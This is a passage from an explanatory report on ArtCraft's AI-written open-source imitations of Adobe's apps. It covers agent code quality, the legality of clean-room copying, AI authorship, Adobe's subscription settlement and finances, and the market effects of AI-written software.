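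The evidence on repairs is less favourable. Late in Carlini's compiler project, the agents' new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before, and he could not get the agents to stop doing this. In March 2026 the research organisation METR reported a study in which maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, for reasons that included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program.

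Chen and colleagues tested how well agents maintain software over longer periods in *SWE-CI* (2026). They built 100 tasks from the histories of real projects, covering an average of about eight months of development, and had agents make the changes in repeated rounds. With most models, the agents got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked. Only Claude Opus models managed more than half.

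Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than all the models in these tests and presumably does better. But PhotoCraft's scores fit the same pattern, since feature breadth was still rising in November while readiness barely changed. To maintain its apps, ArtCraft would have to make its agents put readiness ahead of new features and accept a month or two with no new features or apps, which would give it less to announce on X.

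Somebody also has to keep paying for the agents. Brennan wonders whether ArtCraft will charge for premium features, such as photo editing by an agent. For now the company relies on selling AI images and video, and it could drop the free apps if they stopped bringing in customers. The licence would let anyone continue the work, but a successor would have to pay for the tokens and would start with seventeen unfinished programs. In the meantime, designers who kept using the last version would open clients' files with software that no longer received security fixes.

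## Whether copying the programs this way is lawful

The Tom's Hardware headline mentions "piracy claims" about the Crafting Apps. Software piracy normally means distributing copies of a company's own program. Adobe defines unlicensed apps as Adobe apps that people copy, modify, distribute, share or sell outside the company and its authorised resellers. A copy of Photoshop with the licence check removed fits this definition, but PhotoCraft would fit it only if it contained Adobe's code.

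ArtCraft says it wrote every app from scratch, and Thomas put the word "cleanroom" in the title of his r/SaaS post, which TechSpot links to. If this is true, the apps are not pirated in the ordinary sense. But Adobe also has patents, trademarks and contracts with its customers, and clean-room work is no defence against claims based on those.

### How a clean room works

Under US copyright law, a programmer who writes the same code as someone else without copying it has not infringed. Independent work can be hard to prove when two programs look alike, and a clean room is a way to prove it.

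The best-known example comes from the early PC industry. IBM's PC relied on a small built-in program, the BIOS, to start the machine and connect other software to the hardware. A rival computer needed a BIOS that behaved the same way. In 1984 Phoenix Technologies had one team study IBM's code and describe what each part did, without including any of the code. A second team, which had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new BIOS from that description. Phoenix kept records of what passed between the teams so it could show a court where its code came from.

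A federal judge in California accepted clean-room work as evidence in *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a dispute over microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor. An engineer who had not seen Intel's microcode wrote a new version for the trial, and it still resembled Intel's in places. This suggested that NEC's microcode was similar to Intel's because of the functions it had to perform, not because NEC had copied it.

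### Testing ArtCraft's claim

Thomas does not seem to have described two separate teams, and TweakPC's *Adobe-Klon aus Reverse-Engineering sorgt für Wirbel* (2026) puts the whole group at four people. Separate teams matter less here than they did at Phoenix, which had to separate its engineers because some of them had read IBM's code. Adobe keeps Photoshop's current code secret, so presumably nobody at ArtCraft had read it. Thomas knows Photoshop as a customer, but people in a clean room may know what the program does, as long as they haven't read its code.

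Adobe's code could also have got into ArtCraft's programs through decompiling, which turns the machine code on a customer's computer back into a form a programmer can read. According to TweakPC, ArtCraft's developers describe their method as reverse engineering, in which they used Claude to analyse and rebuild the functions of Adobe's programs. Reverse engineering can include decompiling, but it can also mean observing a program from the outside, which ArtCraft's clean-room rule allows. In *The end to proprietary software*, posted on the forum Free Republic on 10 October, srmanuel (2026) claimed that the team had fed Adobe's machine code into Claude. The post gives no evidence and contradicts ArtCraft's own account.

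Even decompiling a program can be lawful. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the appeals court that covers California held that companies could copy a rival's program to take it apart when they had no other way to learn how its functional parts worked. The court treated this as fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Connectix's finished product, which ran PlayStation games on a computer, contained none of Sony's code. If Claude had instead translated Photoshop's machine code into Rust, the result would be an adaptation of Adobe's program, and ArtCraft would normally need Adobe's permission to distribute it.

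Claude's training is harder to rule out as a source of Adobe's code. In 2013 the Computer History Museum published the code of Photoshop 1.0.1, from 1990, with Adobe's permission and for non-commercial use only. Later that year, hackers stole part of a newer version's code. Claude may well have trained on the 1990 code and could conceivably have trained on some of the stolen code. The 1990 code would be of little use to an agent writing PhotoCraft, because it is in Pascal and assembly language and that version had no layers.

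Open-source editors are a more likely source of copied code. GIMP's code is public, and Claude was presumably trained on it. If Claude reproduced one of GIMP's filters from memory, GIMP's contributors could complain that ArtCraft had no right to offer their work under a permissive licence. FilmCraft's rule about unapproved licences covers only code that an agent knowingly copies, and an agent may not recognise code it has memorised.

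Only Adobe can compare PhotoCraft's code with the current Photoshop's line by line. ArtCraft publishes its code, so Adobe doesn't need to sue or ask permission first.

### Copying functions and menus

American copyright covers the way a programmer has written a program, but not ideas or "methods of operation". Much of the law on software imitation is about how to distinguish the two.

*Lotus v. Borland* was a dispute over a spreadsheet's menus. Borland gave its program, Quattro Pro, the same 469 commands as the popular Lotus 1-2-3, in the same arrangement, so that customers could switch without relearning the commands. It copied none of Lotus's code. In 1995 the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that the menus were a method of operation, like the buttons on a video recorder, and that Borland was free to copy them. The Supreme Court split 4–4 a year later, which left the ruling in place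 but binding only in four New England states and Puerto Rico.

The appeals court that covers Georgia, where Thomas lives, reached a similar result in *MiTek v. Arce* (1996). It held that copyright did not cover the menu structure of a program for laying out wooden roof trusses, because the menus followed the steps a draftsman would take by hand. Adobe would probably rather sue in California, its home state, where neither ruling is binding.

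The Supreme Court came closer to the question in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the programming platform Java for its Android phones. The lines named and organised Java's commands, so copying them let programmers write Android apps with commands they already knew. Google wrote its own code to carry out the commands. The court ruled 6–2 that the copying was fair use, without deciding whether copyright covered the lines.

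ArtCraft advertises PhotoCraft as having "the menus, shortcuts, panels and tools your hands already know," which fits this reasoning well. Adobe could quote the same line as an admission of copying. It could also point out that Google used Java's commands in a new kind of product, while PhotoCraft is an image editor for the same computers and customers as Photoshop.

A European case gives imitators more protection when they copy a program's functions, though the American case that followed was expensive for the imitator. World Programming, a British company, studied a copy of SAS, a widely used statistics package, and wrote software that could run programs written for it, without seeing the SAS source code. In 2012 the European Union's highest court held that the copyright in a program does not cover its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files. On that reasoning,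 ArtCraft may write software that reads and saves PSD files.

SAS Institute also sued in North Carolina for fraud and for breach of the licence that World Programming had accepted when it bought its copy. The licence banned reverse engineering and limited how customers could use the program. A jury awarded $26.4 million, which the court tripled to about $79 million under a state law on unfair trade practices. SAS Institute later brought a separate copyright suit in Texas and lost because it could not show which parts of its program were protected by copyright. World Programming won on copyright in both Europe and the United States but still owed tens of millions of dollars.

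These rulings do not cover the data that comes with a program, such as brush tips, colour tables and fonts. In 1998 Adobe won a copyright case against Southern Software, a font seller. Adobe accused the company's owner of extracting the points that define the outlines of Adobe's letters and stretching them by one percent. A similarly small change would not protect ArtCraft either if its agents had taken data files from Photoshop, though nobody seems to have reported any sign that they did.

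### Copying the appearance

A program can look like Photoshop without sharing any of its code. Apple's suit against Microsoft tested how far copyright protects a program's appearance. Apple objected to 189 similarities between Windows and the Macintosh, including overlapping windows and the use of icons. The court found that an earlier agreement between the companies allowed 179 of them. Copyright did not protect most of the rest, because there are a limited number of ways to put windows and icons on a small screen. In 1994 the appeals court held that Apple could win on overall appearance only if the two interfaces were virtually identical.

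ArtCraft has no agreement with Adobe, so its position is weaker than Microsoft's in that respect. But Adobe would still find the virtual-identity standard hard to meet. Testers complained about PhotoCraft's rough colour pickers and secondary menus, which shows that it is not a perfect visual copy of Photoshop, even if its panels may be where a Photoshop user expects them.

Adobe could also claim trade dress, a kind of trademark in the way a product looks. It would have to prove that customers recognise Photoshop's layout as a sign of Adobe, that the layout is not functional, and that PhotoCraft's version is likely to confuse them. Proving that the layout is not functional would probably be hardest, since a toolbar at the edge of the screen keeps the tools within reach and the picture clear. Photopea's similar layout also makes it harder to argue that customers associate Photoshop's layout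 with Adobe alone.

Guitar makers are fighting over a similar question. In June 2026, Tedium (2026) described a legal complaint that Fender had sent to PRS, whose Silver Sky guitar looks like Fender's Stratocaster. Many musicians think the Stratocaster's shape has become generic, meaning that it no longer identifies one maker. Adobe was pressing Congress that same week for new protections for artists' styles. Such a law might not help Adobe protect the layout of its own programs, but ArtCraft's lawyers would surely draw the comparison.

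### Patents

A patent covers an invention for up to 20 years from the application date, even against someone who invented the same thing independently. Even a perfect clean room would therefore not protect ArtCraft from a patent claim.

Adobe has enforced a patent on its interface before. In 2000 it sued Macromedia, then its main rival, over tabbed palettes, which let users stack panels in one place and drag them apart by their tabs. A jury awarded Adobe $2.8 million in May 2002. About a week later, another jury found that Adobe had infringed Macromedia's patents and awarded Macromedia $4.9 million. The companies settled that summer, and Adobe bought Macromedia in 2005.

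The tabbed-palette patent has expired, and so have any patents on the tools Photoshop had in the 1990s. Copying features from the past 20 years is riskier because patents on them could still be in force. One example is Content-Aware Fill, added to Photoshop in 2010, which removes an object and fills the gap with matching background. To assess the risk, someone would have to compare Adobe's current patents with what PhotoCraft does, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

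Patents also matter to people who only use the apps, because using a patented invention without permission is itself an infringement. The patent permission in the Apache 2.0 licence does not cover Adobe's patents. Companies rarely sue individual users, but a studio with hundreds of copies might want legal advice.

ArtCraft would have one advantage over Macromedia, because in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) the Supreme Court made it easier to invalidate patents that merely apply an abstract idea on a computer. Courts have since invalidated many software patents on that ground.

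### Names and icons

Trademark law stops a company from using a name or logo that would make customers think its product came from someone else. PhotoCraft and Photoshop share only the word "photo", which any maker of photo software may use, and LightCraft and Lightroom share "light". The ending "Craft" also links PhotoCraft and LightCraft to ArtCraft. The name of Stuart Semple's suite, Abode, is much more vulnerable to a trademark claim because it is "Adobe" with two letters swapped.

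ArtCraft may also name Adobe's products to say what its own apps replace, but it must not suggest that Adobe approves of those apps. American courts have allowed this kind of comparison since at least 1968, when a perfume maker won the right to advertise its scent as equal to Chanel No. 5.

Adobe's icons are coloured squares with two letters, such as "Ps" for Photoshop. ArtCraft's icons seem to look very different. When Smith of Tedium joined the project's chat server, he saw two people arguing about whether the icons represented furries, fans of cartoon animals with human traits. Adobe would struggle to convince a court that customers confuse ArtCraft's icons with its own.

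### What Adobe's customers agree to

ArtCraft's legal position is probably weakest on contract. In its general terms of use, Adobe forbids customers to reverse-engineer its software, which it defines to include monitoring a program's inputs and outputs in order to recreate it. Working out a blend mode's formula by testing colours in Photoshop closely fits that definition, so work that follows ArtCraft's clean-room rule may comply with copyright law and still break Adobe's terms.

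Adobe's terms bind only people who have accepted them. Thomas presumably has, since he complains about paying Adobe's cancellation fee. But Adobe would also need to show that he, or someone working for him, used its programs to build the apps. Reading a public manual or watching tutorials would not be enough. Adobe could not enforce the terms against a designer who downloads PhotoCraft but has never had an Adobe account.

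The closest precedent also involved free software. In the late 1990s, volunteers wrote bnetd, an open-source replacement for Battle.net, the games company Blizzard's online multiplayer service. The developers had clicked to accept terms that banned reverse engineering. They argued that federal copyright law, which permits some reverse engineering, overrode the ban. In 2005 an appeals court in St. Louis rejected the argument and held them to the contract.

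The same court found that bnetd broke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by letting people play without Blizzard's check for pirated copies. The Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, so ArtCraft would face a similar claim only if someone had bypassed one, such as Photoshop's licence check, to study the program.

American courts don't all agree on such contracts. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the appeals court in New Orleans refused to enforce a licence's ban on decompiling, because the ban relied on a Louisiana law that conflicted with federal copyright law. In the European Union, a lawful user may observe, study and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, and a contract cannot take this right away. A volunteer in Berlin could therefore compare PhotoCraft with Photoshop with less legal risk than Thomas could in Atlanta.

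### Who owns code that Claude wrote

ArtCraft also faces the question of whether anyone owns the copyright in its own code. An open-source licence permits things that copyright would otherwise forbid, so it has little effect if nobody owns the copyright.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the appeals court in Washington ruled that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The ruling does not settle whether copyright covers work to which a person and an AI both contribute, as at ArtCraft.

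The US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, that writing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of the output, because the same prompt can produce many different results and the user has too little control over which one they get. A person can still own what they write themselves, their changes to the output and a creative arrangement of it. The office decides each case separately, and courts don't have to follow its view.

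On this view, Thomas owns any specifications he wrote and any code he substantially rewrote. He might own part of the overall design if he made the creative decisions about how the code fits together. A routine that an agent wrote overnight from a one-line task would probably belong to nobody. Anthropic gives its customers whatever rights it has in Claude's output, but that doesn't give them a copyright in code that copyright doesn't protect.

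Designers and other developers lose almost nothing if nobody owns some of ArtCraft's code. Its licences require so little that, at worst, a company could copy an unowned routine and leave out the notices. A project under the GPL, such as GIMP, would lose more because it could not require others to publish their changes to unowned code.

Rinkerman (2023), a paper on American law, also discusses whether rights other than copyrights and patents can protect AI-generated content. Trademark law, for example, might let ArtCraft stop someone from releasing a modified version under the name PhotoCraft, even if that person were free to copy all the code.

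Users face a larger risk from code that does have an owner. ArtCraft can't license code that belongs to someone else, so a company that put a PhotoCraft filter in its own product could be liable if the filter turned out to be GIMP's or Adobe's, even if it had copied the filter in good faith. Both of ArtCraft's licences disclaim any warranty, so the company using the filter would bear the cost.

### The chardet dispute

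The closest thing so far to a test of an AI clean room is a dispute over chardet, a small Python library that guesses a text file's encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes on the same terms. In March 2026 its long-time maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released version 7.0, a rewrite he made with Claude Code, under the MIT licence.

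Pilgrim, who had left public life online years earlier, came back to object. He argued that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they knew the old code well, so their rewrite was not a clean-room implementation. He also argued that using an AI to write the new code made no difference.

Blanchard accepted that he had not followed the traditional procedure, but said its purpose was to make sure the new code was not a copy, and that he could show this directly. He had started in an empty folder and told Claude not to base its work on LGPL code. A code plagiarism detector found that no more than 1.29 percent of the new version matched any earlier version.

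That is good evidence that Claude did not copy passages and make small changes to them. It is weaker evidence that the new version was made independently of the old one, because a programmer can reuse a design without copying the code, and Claude had very likely seen chardet's public code in training. The dispute does not seem to have reached a court.

Neither Thomas nor Claude is likely to have seen Photoshop's current code, which gives ArtCraft one advantage over Blanchard. But Thomas may have promised Adobe not to study Photoshop, whereas Blanchard was entitled to read and study chardet. ArtCraft also can't repeat Blanchard's similarity test, because it would need Adobe's code to do so.

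### Adobe's response so far

By the end of November 2026, Adobe had apparently neither commented publicly on the apps nor taken legal action over them. TweakPC mentioned no response on 14 October. A month later, Gen-ai.news still described Thomas's plans to rebuild more software, and Brennan wrote about testing LightCraft on 30 November. The removal of the r/creativecloud post is not evidence that Adobe acted, since moderators or the author can remove a post for many reasons.

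Adobe may have written to ArtCraft privately. A copyright owner normally has three years to sue, so Adobe could bring a claim over the first release as late as 2029. It could wait to see whether the apps become good enough for its customers to switch.

### What each side could argue

Adobe's strongest case would start with the contract. Thomas was a paying customer, he announced that he would match Adobe's programs completely, and his company advertises the same menus and shortcuts. A lawsuit would let Adobe demand the prompts and the records of the agents' sessions. If these showed people running Photoshop and feeding its results to Claude, Adobe would have evidence of a breach much like World Programming's. Adobe could also question other people at ArtCraft under oath, including co-founder Michael Caffrey, whom Rao quotes as saying that the team was "shocked by how well they actually worked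 internally".

Adobe could also bring a copyright claim over the combined effect of the menus, panels, icons and shortcuts. A court might treat reproducing the whole working environment of seven programs to attract the same customers differently from borrowing a few conventions. For deliberate infringement, American courts can award up to $150,000 per copied work without proof of loss, for a maximum of $1.05 million if each of the seven programs counts as one work. An order to stop distributing the apps might hurt ArtCraft more, but it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded and were free to pass on.

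ArtCraft's strongest argument is that it copied only what copyright doesn't protect. Image editors borrow from earlier ones, and Apple's MacPaint had a lasso and a column of tools at the side of the screen six years before Adobe released Photoshop. Designers have also spent years learning where the commands are, and the Supreme Court gave weight to that kind of learning in *Google v. Oracle*. If Adobe could stop anyone from arranging a menu in the same order, its customers would find it harder to use what they have learned in another company's program.

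The agents' logs could also help ArtCraft. Coding agents can log every file they open and every command they run, which would give a more complete record than Phoenix's engineers could keep on paper. If the logs showed that the agents had used only manuals, public specifications and ArtCraft's own tests, Adobe would find that evidence hard to rebut.

On the public evidence, a claim that ArtCraft copied Adobe's code looks weak. A contract claim looks much stronger, although Adobe might struggle to prove it lost much money to unfinished free apps. The patent risk is impossible to judge without knowing which of Adobe's patents are still in force and what they cover.

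### Questions no court has decided

A lawsuit over the Crafting Apps would raise several questions that American courts do not seem to have answered:

- **Does training count as access?** A person who has read a program's code can't join the second team in a clean room. Courts have not decided whether a model that saw the code among trillions of other words is in the same position.
- **How much direction makes a person the author?** Thomas chose the programs to imitate and presumably reviewed some of the results. It is unclear whether that would give him copyright in a large program that agents mostly wrote.
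- **May a direct competitor copy a whole interface?** *Lotus v. Borland* allows it for menus in a few states, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question for the country.
- **Can a contract forbid watching a program run?** Courts have enforced bans on reverse engineering, but Adobe's definition includes ordinary observation. The answer would affect people as well as agents, since a designer who writes a detailed comparison of two image editors also has to watch what both of them do.

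## What it means for Adobe and for subscription software

Many of Adobe's customers have resented its prices and cancellation terms for years, so a free imitation of Photoshop appealed to them before they had tried it. Much of the early enthusiasm for the Crafting Apps therefore had little to do with how well the apps worked.

### Prices, fees and a government lawsuit

In 2012 a new copy of Photoshop CS6 cost $699. At the US prices Adobe set for individuals in 2025, Photoshop alone costs about $23 a month, so a subscriber has paid $699 after two and a half years and still loses the program if they cancel. Someone who would have kept one version for ten years now pays almost four times as much. The subscription is a better deal for people who need many programs for a short time, since the largest CS6 bundle cost $2,599 and the full Creative Cloud bundle costs about $70 a month. Adobe raised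 that monthly price from about $60 when it added more AI features to the bundle in 2025.

The $70 monthly price requires a twelve-month commitment. A customer who cancels after the first two weeks owes half of the remaining payments, so leaving after four months costs about $280. The US government sued Adobe over this "annual paid monthly" plan in June 2024, according to Law Commentary's *Adobe to Pay $150 Million to Resolve Federal Claims* (2026). The Justice Department alleged that Adobe hid the fee from new customers and then used it as a "powerful retention tool". It also accused Adobe of obstructing cancellations with needless steps, delays and unsolicited offers.

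The two sides filed a proposed settlement in March 2026, and the Justice Department's *Adobe Agrees to $150 Million Settlement and Injunction to Resolve Alleged Violations* gives the terms. Adobe agreed to pay $75 million in civil penalties, roughly a day's revenue, and to give customers another $75 million in free services. It denied any wrongdoing, according to No Film School's *Adobe Agrees to $150 Million Settlement Over Alleged Subscription Practices*.

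The order, which needed a court's approval to take effect, lets Adobe keep the fee but requires it to disclose the fee and explain how it is calculated before a customer signs up. Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Reaches $150 Million Deal in Government Auto-Renewal Suit* (2026) adds that this information must appear in the main part of the sign-up process. Adobe must also make cancelling easy and remind customers before a free trial of more than seven days turns into a paid plan with a fee. Its usual trial for individuals lasts seven days, so the reminder requirement may rarely apply.

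Thomas was therefore complaining about a charge that Adobe can still collect. According to Leong, Thomas considers the whole practice of renting software this way predatory.

### Cheers and objections

Ernie Smith lists price among several grievances against Adobe in Tedium. He thinks the company came to care mainly about customers who buy hundreds of licences a year and ignored the many experienced users who were moving to Linux. It also kept adding AI features that pleased the stock market, although many creative people had made clear they did not want them.

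Smith compares ArtCraft to Robin Hood and argues that even people who hate AI have reasons to cheer it on. He accepts that the project is in one sense "fighting AI slop with AI slop" ("slop" is a common insult for careless AI output). But he thinks it addresses real ethical and economic problems with Adobe, and that this matters more than how Thomas made the apps.

Many artists object to AI companies training models on people's work without permission, and they don't want to use the results, even for free. The objection applies to Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as well as to companies that make image generators. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Some software companies have won customers by siding with the artists. Procreate, a popular drawing app for the iPad, promised in 2024 not to add generative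 AI to its products. ArtCraft would be an odd choice for someone who left Adobe over AI, because its main business is selling AI images and video.

Some open-source volunteers who might otherwise welcome a free Photoshop distrust AI-written code like ArtCraft's. In 2024 the Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-written contributions, citing copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, a free operating system, told its developers to presume that such code was legally tainted. Gentoo's ban would not stop its users from installing PhotoCraft, because it covers work on Gentoo itself and not the outside programs it packages.

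Thomas has not tried hard to win them over. TechRadar's *You can now download vibe-coded clones of Word, Excel, and PowerPoint* reports that he called other open-source software "broken" and saw no reason to save it. Volunteers have worked on GIMP for thirty years, and some will have taken that as an insult. But many occasional users may agree with him, and Pearl more politely made a similar criticism of GIMP's menus.

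### The "SaaSpocalypse"

Investors had begun to worry about AI-written software eight months before ArtCraft's release. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic published eleven plugins for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The plugins handled tasks such as legal review, sales and financial analysis, for which companies usually rent specialised programs, an arrangement known as software as a service (SaaS). Share prices then fell, and the fall became known as the "SaaSpocalypse". In *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, Dubach credits the name to the investment bank Jefferies.

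Published estimates of the fall differ because they cover different companies and periods. Platformer's *The case for making your own apps* puts the loss at about $280 billion in 48 hours. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) puts the loss for software and services companies in the S&P 500 at around $1 trillion between 28 January and 10 February. Dubach uses a longer period, in which a large fund of software shares fell 32 percent from its peak the previous September and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared.

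Shares can fall this far without a single customer leaving, because their price depends on profits many years away. A standard formula values a company at next year's profit divided by (r − g), where r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow forever. With r at 10 percent, a hypothetical company that will earn $1 billion next year is worth $20 billion if investors expect growth of 5 percent. If they lower that to 2 percent, it is worth $12.5 billion, a fall of more than a third. Shares could therefore crash within a week if investors changed their expectations for the 2030s.

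Investors changed their minds for more than one reason. Customers might have agents write replacements for the software they rent, or buy agents that do the work directly. Software companies also usually charge per user, so if an agent lets ten designers do the work of twelve, their employer cancels two subscriptions, even if nobody copies Photoshop. That could cost Adobe more than an imitation would, because it affects even companies that are happy with its programs.

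Investors were selling shares in companies that build AI data centres, for fear that the spending would earn too little, and in software companies, for fear that AI would replace software. Dubach reports that Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, thought these fears could not both be right. They could be if competition made AI very cheap, because customers would then get most of the benefit, and both the AI companies and the software companies would earn less than they had hoped.

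Adobe's shares had already fallen well before Anthropic published the plugins, from a record close of nearly $690 in November 2021 to about $350 at the end of 2025. Doubts about Adobe's future in a world of AI-generated pictures had been pushing the price down for some time.

### Adobe's sales kept growing

Adobe's share price fell, but its business did not shrink. The table compares its third fiscal quarter, which ends around the start of September, in two successive years. The earlier figures are from AP's *Adobe* (2025) and the later ones are from Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

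| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.99 billion | $6.76 billion | +13% |
| Profit | $1.77 billion | $1.83 billion | +3% |
| Profit per share | $4.18 | $4.62 | +11% |

Profit grew much more slowly than revenue, so Adobe's profit margin fell. Profit per share looks better mainly because Adobe had fewer shares outstanding. Subscription revenue from creative and marketing professionals, the group that includes most Photoshop users, rose 13 percent to $4.65 billion. That figure includes marketing software, so Creative Cloud alone may have grown faster or slower.

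Adobe said a billion people use its products each month, but most of them pay nothing. Its subscriptions were bringing in $27.5 billion a year, or about $27.50 per active user, while a full Creative Cloud plan costs about $840 a year. Adobe doesn't regularly say how many people pay for Creative Cloud, so outsiders can't easily tell whether subscribers are leaving.

In June, Adobe (2026) reported that yearly revenue from what it calls AI-first products had tripled to more than $500 million. That is only about 2 percent of its subscription revenue. Garg (2026) wrote in *Adobe postQ* that Creative Cloud and Acrobat remained strong that quarter, but that concern lingered about how much money Adobe could make from AI.

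ArtCraft's release has had no measurable effect so far. Adobe's third quarter ended a month before the release, and the company normally publishes its fourth-quarter results in mid-December. Adobe's shares slipped 2.5 percent in September, probably because the midpoint of its revenue forecast was 0.4 percent below what analysts expected. Nobody seems to have attributed any later change in the share price to the Crafting Apps.

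Even the December results may show little effect. Adobe forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $6.8 billion to $6.85 billion. A customer who canceled the $70 plan on 3 October, when Thomas announced the apps, would have cost Adobe about $130 by the end of the quarter. Nearly 400,000 people would have had to cancel then to reduce revenue by $50 million, the width of the forecast range. Many of them would also have owed a cancellation fee, which would offset part of the loss. If ArtCraft takes customers from Adobe, the effect should appear over a year or more, as annual plans come up for renewal.

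### The argument that cheap code threatens Adobe

Another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, but Adobe can charge $840 a year because few companies could afford to write a comparable set of programs. Adobe spent almost $4 billion on research and development in fiscal 2024. The largest imitation project that Shokunin Studio followed had cost an estimated $50,000 or more. If that amount can produce even a rough version of Photoshop, more imitators will appear, and competition should push the price down towards the cost of running the business.

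The weak point in this argument is that Adobe has competed with free, pirated copies of Photoshop since the 1990s, and those copies have every feature. On a page for people who find they are using a pirated copy, Adobe tries to persuade them to pay by offering customer care, technical support and safety, none of which they could get by copying the code.

| What a subscriber pays for | ArtCraft's nearest equivalent | Could agents supply it cheaply? |
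|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Early versions, updated often | Partly, though people have to find many of the faults |
| Support | A chat server and bug reports | Partly, but nobody owes the user an answer |
| Shared file formats | Support for PSD and some others | Partly, since Adobe controls its own formats |
| Training | Menus that Photoshop users already know | Mostly done |
| Fonts and stock pictures | Whatever the user already has | No, because someone has to license them |
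| Cloud storage and shared review | Files on the user's own computer | The code, but not the servers |
| Legal cover for generated images | None; the licences disclaim any warranty | No |

An imitation benefits most from existing training. Schools teach Photoshop and employers ask for it in job advertisements, which has made it hard for rivals to displace. An editor with a new layout would need its own teachers and textbooks, but PhotoCraft's users can learn from most of Photoshop's because a lesson that starts with Image > Adjustments still makes sense.

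Adobe says it trained Firefly, its own image generator, on licensed stock pictures and on works whose copyright has expired. It promises some business customers that it will pay if somebody sues them over certain pictures Firefly makes. A bank's advertising department may care more about this legal cover than about any brush tool. An agent could write the same promise, but it would be worthless without a company able to pay the damages.

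For most professionals, though, reliability and file exchange matter more, and it is easy to underestimate how much faults in either cost. A designer whose time is worth $50 an hour can pay for a year of Creative Cloud with about 17 hours of work, or 20 minutes a week. If the free apps waste more time than that, they cost the designer more than Creative Cloud does. They are still cheaper for hobbyists who don't put a price on their time.

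Adobe's most serious competitor of the past decade, Figma, offered teams a better way to work rather than a cheap copy of Adobe's software. It let several designers work on the same screen layout at once in a web browser, an idea that an agent following Photoshop's feature list would not have come up with. Figma took most of the market for designing apps and websites, although Adobe had a competing program. Adobe agreed in 2022 to buy Figma for $20 billion, but gave up after regulators in Europe and Britain objected, and paid Figma a $1 billion fee.

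AI-written code could still help the next Figma. A small company with a good idea can now have agents write the ordinary parts of an editor, such as layers and file export, and spend its time on what is new. It could even start from PhotoCraft, since the licence permits that. Adobe should probably worry more about such a competitor than about losing current customers to ArtCraft.

### Free rivals that came first

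GIMP has always been free, with no obvious effect on Adobe's sales. Affinity, a polished set of programs for photographs, drawing and page layout, is a better comparison. Its maker sold it for a one-off price for years and won over many people who disliked subscriptions. The design company Canva bought the maker in 2024 and made Affinity free on 30 October 2025.

Affinity therefore became free between the two quarters in the table of Adobe's results, and Adobe's revenue rose 13 percent. Nobody knows what the figure would have been if Affinity had remained a paid product. Adobe may have lost hobbyists and made up the revenue through price rises and sales to large companies. But if a finished, well-supported free editor from a company with hundreds of millions of users had no visible effect on Adobe's revenue in a year, an early alpha is unlikely to have a larger one in a few months.

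In video, the free version of DaVinci Resolve is good enough for many professionals, and its owner, Blackmagic Design, sells the full version for a one-time payment. Adobe's Premiere has lost some editors to Resolve, particularly those who wanted Resolve's colour tools, but Adobe does not publish Premiere's sales separately.

These companies can afford to give software away because they sell something else. Blackmagic makes cameras and editing equipment. Canva sells subscriptions, which Affinity users need for the program's AI features. Like Canva, ArtCraft offers a free editor alongside paid AI, but it has far less money and its editor is much less finished. Canva is probably a bigger threat to ArtCraft than Adobe is, because it already offers the same people a better program for free.

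Free rivals may have affected Adobe in ways that don't appear in its sales. Adobe now offers a lot for free itself, and its finance chief, Steve Day, told investors in September that the company was gaining users through free accounts. Affinity also makes it riskier for Adobe to raise the price of Photoshop again. Customers can also cite PhotoCraft when asking for a discount, even if they don't mean to switch.

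### Adobe's course in 2026

Adobe has put a lot of effort into letting AI operate its software. Its connector, released in April, lets Claude use more than 50 Adobe tools. Someone can ask Claude to straighten a set of portraits and blur the backgrounds without opening Photoshop or knowing which commands to use. According to Adobe, anyone with a Claude account can start using the connector free, and people who sign in with an Adobe account get higher limits, more tools and the ability to save work between sessions. The day before the connector came out, Adobe released a public test version of Firefly AI Assistant, which does similar work inside Adobe's own service.

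If many people come to work this way, PhotoCraft's familiar menus and Adobe's own interface will both be worth less, because fewer people will use them. A person who asks Claude to brighten a picture doesn't much care whose code does it, and Claude can already operate PhotoCraft. Adobe would then have to compete on the quality and price of each operation, on a service run by Anthropic, whose model Thomas used to write the imitations. Staying out of Claude might have been worse, since users could have gone to one of the other connectors.

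Adobe also no longer insists on its own AI models. Anil Chakravarthy, an executive who became its chief on 1 December, told investors that Adobe would offer customers a choice of models inside its programs and pick the best one for each job, which is much the same as what ArtCraft sells.

Chakravarthy's background suggests that Adobe expects to grow by selling to large companies. He ran the side of the business that helps them manage their dealings with customers, and had not run Creative Cloud, according to *Adobe picks an enterprise data leader to run Photoshop's owner* (Stan, 2026). He replaced Shantanu Narayen, who had led Adobe through its move to subscriptions. Large companies are the customers least likely to switch to ArtCraft, because they want contracts, support and a vendor they can hold legally responsible. Chakravarthy's appointment will not reassure freelancers who share Smith's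 suspicion that Adobe has lost interest in them.

### Imitations of other companies' software

When Thomas's versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint came out in October, they seemed less advanced than the Adobe imitations. Microsoft can probably ignore them for now, since the free LibreOffice has opened Office files for years without hurting Microsoft's sales much.

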